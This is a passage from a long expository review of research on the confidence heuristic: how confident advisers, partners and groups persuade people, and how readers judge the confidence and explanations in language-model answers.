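The proposed experiment would need claims that people know something about, since thinking can't uncover facts they never learned. Researchers should avoid asking for truth ratings at the start, because those ratings could reduce the repetition effect that the experiment is meant to measure. The claims people aren't asked to check can provide the baseline instead. The experiment would also be worth repeating with a separate group for each condition, in case being asked to check some claims makes people warier of the others.

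## Confident partners and advisers

People who know too little to check a claim often trust whoever sounds sure, a shortcut called the confidence heuristic. It works if people who know more are more confident, and more confident people are more persuasive. The better-informed person then wins the argument by sounding more confident, even if nobody can explain why that person's answer is right.

Thomas and McFadyen proposed this chain as a theory in 1995, without running experiments. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) report in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that Thomas and McFadyen assumed people generally express a belief as firmly as they hold it, and that listeners give more weight to firmer statements. They showed mathematically that two people can then share what they know efficiently, provided they want the same outcome. The theory applies best to knowledge that is hard to put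 into words. If a woman choosing between two houses with her partner has a strong but vague sense that the first is better built, her partner can learn something from how sure she sounds.

In 2004, Price and Stone, who did not know of this work, gave the name "confidence heuristic" to only the second half of the chain, in which listeners trust a confident adviser. Listeners can do this whether or not the adviser's confidence comes from knowledge.

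### Pairs with a shared reward

Pulford and colleagues ran the first experiments on the whole chain. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a criminal out of nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness, like those police produce from witnesses' descriptions, and could not see their partner's. On most trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled one of the faces and the other's resembled none of them, and the partners took turns having the good likeness. They could talk for up to two minutes before each wrote down a choice. Both earned 40p if they chose the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

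In the second experiment, participants had the simpler task of saying which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. For one member of each pair, the third shape was nearly the same size as one of the two, while for the other member it was halfway between them. The third experiment repeated this task, but some pairs sat in separate rooms and could communicate only by instant message.

| | Experiment 1 (faces, 56 people) | Experiment 2 (shapes, 82 people) | Experiment 3 (shapes, 78 people) |
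|---|---|---|---|
| Pair agreed on the answer that the strong evidence favoured | 60.9% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Pair agreed on another answer | 31.9% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Pair disagreed | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

Pulford and colleagues also had other people do the tasks alone. Those given a good likeness picked the right face 73% of the time, and those given a poor one only 7%. In the pairs, members with the good likeness were right 66% of the time and their partners 60%. Two minutes of conversation therefore lowered the informed members' accuracy by about 7 percentage points and raised their partners' by 53, a large advantage for the truth.

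The informed member prevailed less often with faces than with shapes partly because the faces were harder. Someone who has picked the wrong face can't lead her partner to the right one. The 61% in the first experiment, with faces, is about five-sixths of what informed people scored alone, and the 86% in the second, with shapes, is about 95% of what they scored alone.

The chain worked even though participants were not well calibrated. When people judged the shapes alone with weak evidence, they were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but were about 74% sure on average. With strong evidence, they were right 90.5% of the time and about 86% sure. A listener choosing between two partners only needs the better-informed one to sound surer, which was usually the case. A listener with a single adviser can't make that comparison, so she could easily mistake 74% confidence based on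 almost no evidence for real knowledge.

These experiments show that the informed member usually prevails, but they are weaker evidence that confidence is the reason. Pulford and colleagues varied how much people knew, not how sure they sounded, and participants rated their confidence only after the discussion. In the first experiment, an informed member could also win by describing a matching ear or hairstyle. The shapes gave people much less to describe, and the informed member won more often, which suggests that confidence explains much of the informed member's success.

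### Signs of confidence in conversation

Some pairs told each other how confident they were. One student, looking for the criminal's face, said he was "near 75 to 80" per cent sure, and his partner gave way because that was much higher than her own figure. Others used phrases such as "pretty sure" or admitted they had no idea.

With the shapes, conversations were often only a few words long, and timing seems to have mattered more. In the third experiment, members with strong evidence were the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials. Members who suggested an answer first more often also got their way more often, whether their evidence was strong (a correlation of 0.40) or weak (0.43). Simply speaking first was not reliably related to getting their way, perhaps because people with weak evidence often opened by asking what the other thought.

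Quick answers are a useful sign of knowledge as long as people who don't know hold back. But anyone can answer quickly, and the correlation among members with weak evidence suggests that doing so may help them prevail too. Members who described themselves as more dominant and less open to new experience also prevailed more often when their evidence was weak, but these traits made no detectable difference when it was strong.

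Pulford and colleagues expected pairs to do better face to face, where they could use facial expressions and tone of voice, but found no significant difference between conversation and instant messaging. With only 39 pairs, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

Tone of voice can convey confidence. In *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) edited recordings to make the speaker's pitch fall or rise at the ends of sentences. In the first of three experiments, 277 people heard strong or weak arguments for a tax on junk food. Across the experiments, a falling pitch made speakers seem more confident and made listeners think harder about the message, which helped strong arguments more than weak ones. So a confident voice can make people more discerning when it draws their attention to the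 content. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the tax would affect the listeners. They cite earlier work in which a confident voice also persuaded distracted listeners, who presumably gave the arguments little thought.

### Shared and conflicting interests

A person who shares her partner's interests has a reason to be honest about how little she knows. Suppose a member with weak evidence bluffs her partner into accepting her answer about the shapes. If she is right 53% of the time, as people were when they worked alone, each of them earns on average:

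0.53 × 40p + 0.47 × 20p = 30.6p

If she admits her doubt and they choose the informed member's answer, each earns:

0.905 × 40p + 0.095 × 20p = 38.1p

Bluffing costs her 7.5p, as much as it costs her partner. If the experimenter instead pays her 40p whenever her partner accepts her answer, right or wrong, admitting doubt can only lose her money, so she should always sound sure.

How much a listener can learn from confidence depends on how many people bluff. Let k be the share of advisers who know the answer, and suppose they all sound sure. Let b be the probability that an adviser who doesn't know sounds sure anyway. By Bayes' rule:

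P(knows | sounds sure) = k / (k + (1 − k) × b)

Suppose half of advisers know the answer and sound sure of it. If none of the others bluff, every adviser who sounds sure knows the answer. If half of the others bluff, the probability that a confident adviser knows it falls to 67%. If they all bluff, it is 50%, and the listener learns nothing from an adviser's confidence.

A listener can allow for an adviser's conflict of interest when it is obvious. Pulford and colleagues expect a customer to discount a used-car dealer's assurance that a car will last another five years. A consultant who wants to give good advice but also wants the contract is harder to judge.

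People adjust their stated confidence to suit their interests. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had participants state how well they thought they had done on an IQ test before deciding whether to enter a contest that the higher scorer would win. Men overstated their confidence when they would benefit from deterring a rival, and both men and women understated it when they would benefit from attracting one. Players were still much more likely to enter when they had stated more confidence than their rival, so these statements influenced decisions even though both sides had reason to distort them.

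Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some advisers knowingly give overconfident advice because they expect to benefit from it, or expect to be worse off if they admit uncertainty.

### The appeal of overconfident advisers

That expectation is often correct. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. Both were right about the same number of stocks, but one was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the research, reports that two-thirds would have hired him. Most students also thought he knew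 more.

The students may have had a better reason for this than it seems. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that both advisers favoured the same outcome for every stock and were right about 18 of the 24, while the overconfident one added 15 percentage points to his estimate. Suppose that the moderate adviser says 75% every time and the other says 90%. On the 18 stocks they get right, the overconfident adviser is closer to what happened. He is further off on only six. A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared errors, so that lower is better:

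moderate: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875

overconfident: 0.75 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.90² = 0.21

The moderate adviser is slightly better by this measure, but a student who compared the two stock by stock would have seen the other come closer three times out of four. The experiment shows that overconfidence can attract people even when they see the results, but it doesn't show that they ignored accuracy.

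Confidence might work differently for experts. Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that reviewers without expertise were more persuasive when they sounded certain, and experts when they sounded uncertain, perhaps because the mismatch caught people's interest. In a later Registered Report, other researchers repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people and did not find this pattern. Certainty made experts more persuasive (d = 0.28, interval 0.03 to 0.52). It also helped non-experts a little, but that effect could be due to chance (d = 0.10, interval −0.10 to 0.34). The intervals overlap too much to show that experts gain more.

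The overall effect of certainty in the replication was 0.18, about half the average effect of a single repetition in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. In an extension that controlled for the reason the reviewer gave for being certain or uncertain, the effect was 0.25. Sounding certain makes a stranger's restaurant recommendation more persuasive, but certainty alone won't win many people over.

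Some people may also distrust too much confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. Both findings could be right, because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily question their first impressions.

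### Advisers whose errors come to light

If listeners punish confident errors, advisers have a reason to admit doubt. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, used written testimony to test whether listeners do. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than an uncertain one, but the order reversed when the transcript revealed that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half. In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident, and the same reversal occurred once both witnesses had made an error.

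Jurors have some reason to trust confident witnesses. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that witnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate, provided the police test their memory properly. In the experiments by Tenney and colleagues, people stopped trusting a witness whose confidence was unjustified, but they had been shown the witness's error, which listeners elsewhere often have to look for.

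Sah and colleagues examined what happens when errors are harder to find. Participants estimated people's weight from photographs of their head and shoulders, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. They knew that the adviser had seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%, and each was either right every time or wrong every time over five photographs. The researchers measured influence as:

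|final estimate − first estimate| / |adviser's estimate − first estimate|

A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 usually means that she adopted it completely.

In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They rated the adviser who was confident and wrong as the least credible (2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for the one who was hesitant and wrong). Accurate advisers had much more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 compared with 0.54), but confidence made no reliable difference to influence.

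The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some received this information free, some could not get it, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. These are the average values for influence:

| Information about accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Not available | 0.93 | 0.60 |
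| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. When participants could not check, they followed confident advisers almost completely, whether the advice was right or wrong. They rated these advisers more cautiously. They rated an accurate, confident adviser's credibility at 3.54 when they could not check and 4.41 when they could, but he influenced them about equally in both cases. Asking people whether they trust a source may therefore understate how much they rely on it.

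Offering the information for sale did not solve the problem, because only 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Declining to buy may have been sensible, since the information cost a ticket, which was half the most they could earn from a photograph. But checking is more informative when the adviser is confident. Suppose a listener wonders whether an adviser is as reliable as he claims or is right only 10% of the time. If he claims to be 95% sure, an error is 18 times as likely under the second possibility as under the first (0.90 / 0.05), but if he claims to be 30% sure, it is only about 1.3 times as likely (0.90 / 0.70).

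The ratings also give a rough idea of how often listeners must discover errors before bluffing stops paying. With free information, sounding confident cost an inaccurate adviser 0.59 points of credibility. With none, it gained advisers 0.34 points. If q is the chance that listeners learn about the errors, an inaccurate adviser does better by sounding sure when:

(1 − q) × 0.34 > q × 0.59

This holds as long as q is below about 37%. The real threshold could be higher, because these advisers were wrong five times in a row and most bad advisers would be harder to recognise. An adviser who cares only about influence has even less reason to admit doubt. Even when information was free, there was no sign that confident advisers who were wrong had less influence than hesitant advisers who were equally wrong.

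Advisers can also imitate good calibration by hesitating over a few predictions at random, which takes no extra knowledge. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. It is reasonable to look for such variation, because people who know the limits of their knowledge are surer of some answers than of others.

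### Overconfidence that comes from trying to persuade

An overconfident adviser may sincerely believe what they say. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave people a general-knowledge test and then two tasks. In one, people wrote a short essay to convince reviewers that they had done well. In the other, they estimated their own score and earned more for an accurate estimate. Those who wrote the essay first gave higher estimates than those who estimated first, although the two groups' scores were very similar and overestimating could lose them money. The essay writers seem to have persuaded themselves that they had done well.

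Some participants could choose ten of the questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. Those who had to persuade reviewers tended to choose questions that gave them flattering results. The resulting confidence also made people better at convincing reviewers.

People in the persuasion group estimated their scores after writing the essay, so the writing itself may have made them overconfident. An earlier experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, which Soldà and colleagues summarise, avoids this problem. Participants who knew they would have to persuade an interviewer of their ability were already more overconfident before the interview began. Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, and those whose confidence rose because of it were more persuasive.

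Thomas and McFadyen assumed that people state their beliefs as firmly as they hold them. An adviser who has convinced herself does so, but her confidence comes partly from wanting to persuade, which makes it a poorer guide to what she knows. A listener would do better to ask what evidence she looked at, and whether she looked for any that might have proved her wrong, than to ask whether she is being honest, which won't reveal the problem.

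## Confidence against argument in group decisions

People in a group can ask each other for evidence instead of following whoever sounds surest, but sometimes nobody has evidence they can put into words. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Optimally interacting minds*. Two people watched two displays in quick succession, each showing six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. One patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast than the others, and each person privately chose which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. When one person had noticed the patch and the other had missed it, they could tell each other little beyond how sure they were.

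### Pooling confidence

Bahrami and colleagues' measure of sensitivity, s, is higher for people who can detect fainter targets. If two partners share nothing but their confidence, and make the best possible use of it, the sensitivity of the pair is:

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two partners who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 2/√2 = 1.41 together, better than either alone. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches 1.3/√2 = 0.92, worse than the better partner alone. A pair outperforms its better member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity.

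The formula comes from treating each person's impression as the true difference in contrast, Δ, plus random noise with a spread of σ. Sensitivity, s, is 1/σ, apart from a constant. In this model, as *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets out, a person's confidence depends on their impression divided by their own σ. This ratio is positive if they favour one display and negative if they favour the other, and it has an average of Δ × s and a spread of 1. If the partners add their ratios and decide by the sign of the total, that total has an average of Δ × (s₁ + s₂) and a spread of √2. Dividing the average by the spread gives the formula.

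The weaker partner's number is mostly noise, but it varies just as much as the better partner's. Noise therefore makes her feel very sure about as often as it does him, and he can't tell when this has happened. If the partners also knew how reliable each of them was, they could give her less weight, and the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²). That is 1.04 for the unequal pair, slightly better than the better partner alone. For a target that the better partner gets right 84% of the time, the model gives:

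| Partners' sensitivities | Weaker partner alone | Pair that shares confidence only | Pair that also knows each partner's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 and 0.3 | 62% | 82% | 85% |

The confidence-only formula fitted the results of the experiments well. In the first, 15 pairs whose partners had similar ability did better together than their better members did alone. In the second, with 11 pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one or both partners' displays on random trials. Pairs still gained when both partners had the same amount of noise, but not reliably when only one of them had it. When the weaker partner had less than 40% of the better one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the better partner.

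Two more experiments separated talking from feedback. Pairs who could talk did better than their better member without learning the right answers, but pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. So for partners of similar ability, sharing confidence itself makes joint decisions more accurate.

The pairs that Pulford and colleagues studied did well even though one partner knew almost nothing. The uninformed partners may have noticed that their evidence was weak and deferred, whereas nobody told participants in the second experiment here that one partner's display might be worse.

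### Equal weight for unequal partners

A pair could avoid the loss by listening less to its weaker member, but people find this hard. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) found in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* that partners in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however much they differed in ability. They did so even when they received explicit feedback about the difference or could earn money for joint accuracy. According to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, the better partner tends to give the other's opinion too much weight, and the worse partner too little.

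*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may do this to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a difficult decision. The review also notes that members of small groups come to express similar levels of confidence, which makes it harder to see who is more able.

This matching can also help, because the same expression of confidence can mean very different things from different people, as *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (2023) points out. One person may say "fairly sure" when another who is just as confident would say "certain". *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, a recent study of pairs, describes earlier work by Fusaroli and colleagues in which pairs gained more accuracy the more their ways of expressing confidence converged over time. A common scale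 makes two equally good partners easier to compare, but if one partner is much better, the two need to keep sounding different.

### Questions that most people get wrong

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that pairs can benefit from confidence without talking. Koriat had 38 people do the same visual task alone and rate their confidence, then grouped their results into 19 pairs with similar scores. For each trial, he took the more confident member's answer, after adjusting the ratings so that habitually confident people didn't always win. The answers chosen this way were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%.

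He then applied the rule to questions that most people get wrong. Participants had judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area, and the pictures included many misleading ones. These are the percentages of correct answers over both tasks:

| | Better member | Surer member's answer | Less sure member's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
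| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

Following the more confident member instead of the more accurate one raises accuracy by 3.4 points on the first kind of question and lowers it by 6.7 points on the second, misleading kind. On these figures, following the more confident member lowers overall accuracy when misleading questions make up more than about a third of the total.

Koriat's explanation is that people answer by considering a few things that come to mind, more or less at random, and feel sure if these all favour the same answer. Different people draw on much the same pool of considerations, so when the pool favours an answer, more people choose it and they are more confident in it.

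Suppose people are deciding whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Each thinks of three considerations, from a pool in which 70% favour Sydney (it is bigger and more famous). They go with the majority of the three and feel sure only if all three agree.

| Considerations | Share of people | Answer | Sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for Sydney | 34.3% | Sydney | Yes |
| Two for Sydney, one for Canberra | 44.1% | Sydney | No |
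| One for Sydney, two for Canberra | 18.9% | Canberra | No |
| Three for Canberra | 2.7% | Canberra | Yes |

About 78% of people wrongly answer "Sydney", and 44% of them are sure, compared with only 12.5% of those who correctly answer "Canberra". When two people disagree and one is surer, the surer one is wrong about 84% of the time. A pair that follows its surer member, and tosses a coin when both are equally sure, is right only 16% of the time, compared with 22% for one person alone. If the more common and more confident answer had been correct, the same rule would have raised accuracy from 78% to 84%.

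In this model, a confident answer is mainly a sign of what most people would say. That is useful when most people are right. But repetition can make the majority wrong, and Koriat lists illusory truth among the cases where shared beliefs are false. If most members of a group have heard the same falsehood several times, those who believe it will probably be surer than those who doubt it. A group that follows its surest members would then strengthen the effect of repetition.

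Koriat's pairs never met, so they could not correct an error by discussing it. However, *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that in further studies by Koriat, partners kept relying on confidence even when it misled them, and that a pair can then do worse than one person alone.

Getting to know a partner doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who never learn the right answers judge an adviser by how often he agrees with them, especially when they feel sure. If the listener is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two possible answers:

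P(agree) = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. Given enough questions, she can therefore tell which adviser is better. But an adviser who makes exactly the same mistakes as she does will always agree with her, so she will trust him most even though he is right only 70% of the time.

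In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people received advice from advisers whose errors were independent. Participants rated the more accurate advisers and the better-calibrated ones more highly. Among the 23 who had no feedback after each trial, the differences were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made the advice depend on participants' own judgements, and participants without feedback misjudged their advisers in the way the theory predicts.

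### Reasoning problems

A person who has solved a logic puzzle can often show the others why the answer is right. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether such explanations persuade people by themselves. They told 215 people online that Paul is looking at Linda and Linda at Patrick, and that Paul is married but Patrick is not. They asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

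Participants rated their confidence in their answer and then read a printed argument against it, adapted from one by an earlier participant. They had no tone of voice or facial expression to go by. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of those could explain the right answer correctly. None of the 19 who had understood the problem from the start was persuaded by the argument for the wrong answer. Among those who were wrong, the more confident half changed their minds about as often as the less confident half (42% and 36%, a difference that could be due to chance).

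The argument didn't persuade people merely by sounding logical. In an altered version of the puzzle, the argument no longer worked and the correct answer was "cannot be determined". Trouche and colleagues gave the argument to 26 other people who had answered this version correctly, and only one changed her answer.

Trouche and colleagues next had 98 students at a Swiss university solve the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. After exclusions, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one member had found the answer alone, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of them, a single student won over others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. The most confident member had been wrong in four of the 11 groups, and none of these members persuaded their group. The researchers left out one other group, which rejected a correct member's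 answer on the grounds that some people, such as widowers, may be neither married nor unmarried. Counting it as a failure would make the result 11 out of 12.

The students also seem to have understood the answer instead of just going along with others. Of the 55 whose groups got it right, 31 then solved two new puzzles alone, including one that anyone who had only learned to say "yes" would have got wrong.

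Ten-year-olds did almost as well on two of three arithmetic problems. Of the 15 groups where at least one child had the right answer, 14 adopted it, and in 12 of those only one child had found it. In 12 of the 15 groups, the most confident child had not found the right answer, but 11 of these groups still adopted it.

The results were different for the third problem, in which a stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10 because they count buying the stamp back at a higher price as a loss. Only eight of the 13 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer, and only four of seven did when the most confident child was wrong. A child can get €20 by adding up the payments and still be unable to explain what is wrong with the argument for €10. Trouche and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard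 to contradict a confident child.

### Conflicting results on confidence and argument

Earlier research found that confidence had a larger influence, even in mathematics. In a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, which Trouche and colleagues summarise, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident member was right, all 24 pairs adopted that member's answer, but when the more confident member was wrong, seven out of 12 pairs still did. In 2013, Aramovich and Larson also found that confidence influenced discussions more than correctness did, partly because the only person in a group with the right answer often kept quiet if unsure of it.

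One possible reason for the conflict is that people can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Someone who has guessed is likely to be unsure and can't explain the answer, so her failure to persuade others is weak evidence about the power of good arguments. Trouche and colleagues avoided this by counting an answer as correct only if the person also justified it properly, or by using problems whose answers people were unlikely to guess. But they chose problems on which arguments were most likely to work, so the results show what people can do with a good argument rather than what usually happens in meetings.

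The silence of unsure members is harder to dismiss, because an argument can't persuade people who never hear it. The Swiss students had just written down their reasons, which may have made them more willing to speak. They had also rated their confidence before the discussion. A student who understood the puzzle may have sounded surer once she began to explain it, and the ratings would have missed this. That problem doesn't affect the printed arguments, which persuaded many people without any speaker.

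Reasons also matter in larger groups. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a surprising but correct answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Estimates that people can discuss but not prove

Many everyday questions fall between faint images and logic puzzles, because people can give reasons for an answer without being able to prove it. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 discussions by 211 teams estimating numbers. Silver and Mellers gave the diameter of Neptune and the population of Madagascar as examples in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Participants entered an estimate and their confidence in it, talked with their group for two or three minutes, and then entered a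 new estimate. They did not have to agree.

The researchers measured whether the members of each group with more accurate first estimates were also more confident. When they were, the group was more likely to improve its average estimate through discussion, even after allowing for how much its members knew at the start. This match between confidence and accuracy mattered more than the group's overall level of confidence.

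Following the most confident member can make a group's estimate better or worse, depending on how accurate that member is. Suppose three people estimate Neptune's diameter at 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 km, an average of about 33,300 km. The true figure is about 49,000 km. If the person who said 50,000 is the most confident and the others move halfway towards that estimate, the average rises to about 41,700 km. If the person who said 20,000 is the most confident and the others move halfway towards that estimate instead, the average falls to about 26,700 km.

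Groups could not tell whether discussion had improved their estimates. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they became more confident after about 90% of discussions, but their average estimate improved after only about 55% to 60%. So at least 30% of the discussions made groups more confident without making their average estimate more accurate.

Silver and colleagues measured how well confidence matched knowledge in each group but did not control it, so better-calibrated groups may have gained partly for other reasons, such as having members who were more careful in general. In the interview, Mellers suggests that groups ask each member for a reason they might be wrong, hear everyone's estimate, and change an estimate only if they trust the reasons for doing so. She and Silver were still testing this advice.

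### When nobody can demonstrate the answer

According to Laughlin and Ellis (1986), cited by Trouche and colleagues, a group member can demonstrate an answer only if they have the ability, motivation and time to explain it, and the others know enough to recognise that the explanation is right. The same answer can therefore be demonstrable in one group but not in another. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, discussion made children's answers worse on a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which 13-year-olds had probably never learned. Given what the group knew, the children with the wrong answer may have had the better arguments.

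Groups depend most on confidence when nobody can demonstrate the answer. Two witnesses who disagree about whether a man had a beard can do little but compare how sure they are, and the same is largely true of colleagues with different hunches about an investment. Their own doubts probably increase this dependence, since nine experiments in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005) found that people relied more on a speaker's confidence the less confident they were themselves.

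Even a long argument demonstrates its conclusion only if listeners can check it. People could check the argument about Linda in their heads, but they can't do that with the dozen factual claims an AI persuader may make in one conversation. When a group can look up a fact, it doesn't have to rely on confidence at all. For example, a group with an atlas can look up Canberra instead of asking who feels surest about it.

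When nobody can look up the answer to a question, a group can still argue about its parts. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, describes three studies in which groups discussed estimates in online chatrooms. Groups that broke a problem into parts did better than groups that mainly combined their first guesses, and people could quickly learn to do this. To estimate how many piano tuners work in a city, for example, a group can ask how many households own a piano, how often a piano needs tuning and how many pianos one person can tune in a year. Nobody can prove the final number, but a hesitant member who knows the city's population can correct a confident one who has it wrong.

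## Confident and detailed answers from AI systems

People usually read an AI system's answer alone, with no tone of voice to go by and nobody to argue the other side. Unless they look the answer up, they have to judge it by how confident it sounds and how much explanation it gives. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can judge a language model's answers from its explanations.

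### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities, but researchers can use them to measure the model's confidence in an answer. If the model gives the letter C a probability of 46% on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in answer C is 46%. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence this way for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on exam questions in subjects such as physics and history. They also gave trivia questions to GPT-4o mini, then showed it each of its own answers and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

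In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues scored these estimates, and the models' own confidence, in two ways. One was the calibration error, which sorts estimates into bands and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

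Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in each of another 40, of which 45% are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

The other score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The corresponding figure for true and false news headlines was about 79%.

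| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Right answer gets the higher estimate, model | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Right answer gets the higher estimate, readers | 59% | 60% | 59% |

The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were right, and the explanations passed little of it on.

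Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because of how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted similar numbers of questions at every level of model confidence, so they included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% from past experience would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

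The accuracy figures are dated, because all three models are old and newer ones would get many more of these questions right. But wording was still a poor guide to accuracy in *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, May 2026), which put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download. The researchers asked each question once in full and once with an essential detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" About 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

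The models hedged more often when they were wrong (25% of wrong answers) than when they were right (11% of right answers). At these rates, a reader who looked up only the hedged answers would check 17% of all answers and catch 25% of the errors, compared with 17% of the errors if they checked the same number of answers at random. The models were instructed to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

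### Surer wording and longer explanations

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to word each answer as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. For all three models, the 179 participants trusted an answer more with each step from "not sure" to "sure".

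Participants also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave the right answer the higher estimate in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the analysis favoured no real difference. Longer explanations therefore led them to believe more of the wrong answers.

Unlike the argument about Linda, explanations of exam questions were hard for these participants to check. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

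The experiment may slightly understate the value of long explanations, because the models had to give reasons for doubt even when an answer was clearly right. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together, then suggested they might be moving in different directions. Explanations that reflected a real weakness in the answer might have been more useful.

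A long answer can also make omissions harder to notice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them AI-written plans from which the researchers had removed an important step. People who relied on this advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the omission. In the second of two studies, which randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, the advice increased people's confidence in the AI system and in themselves.

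### Plain statements and emphatic ones

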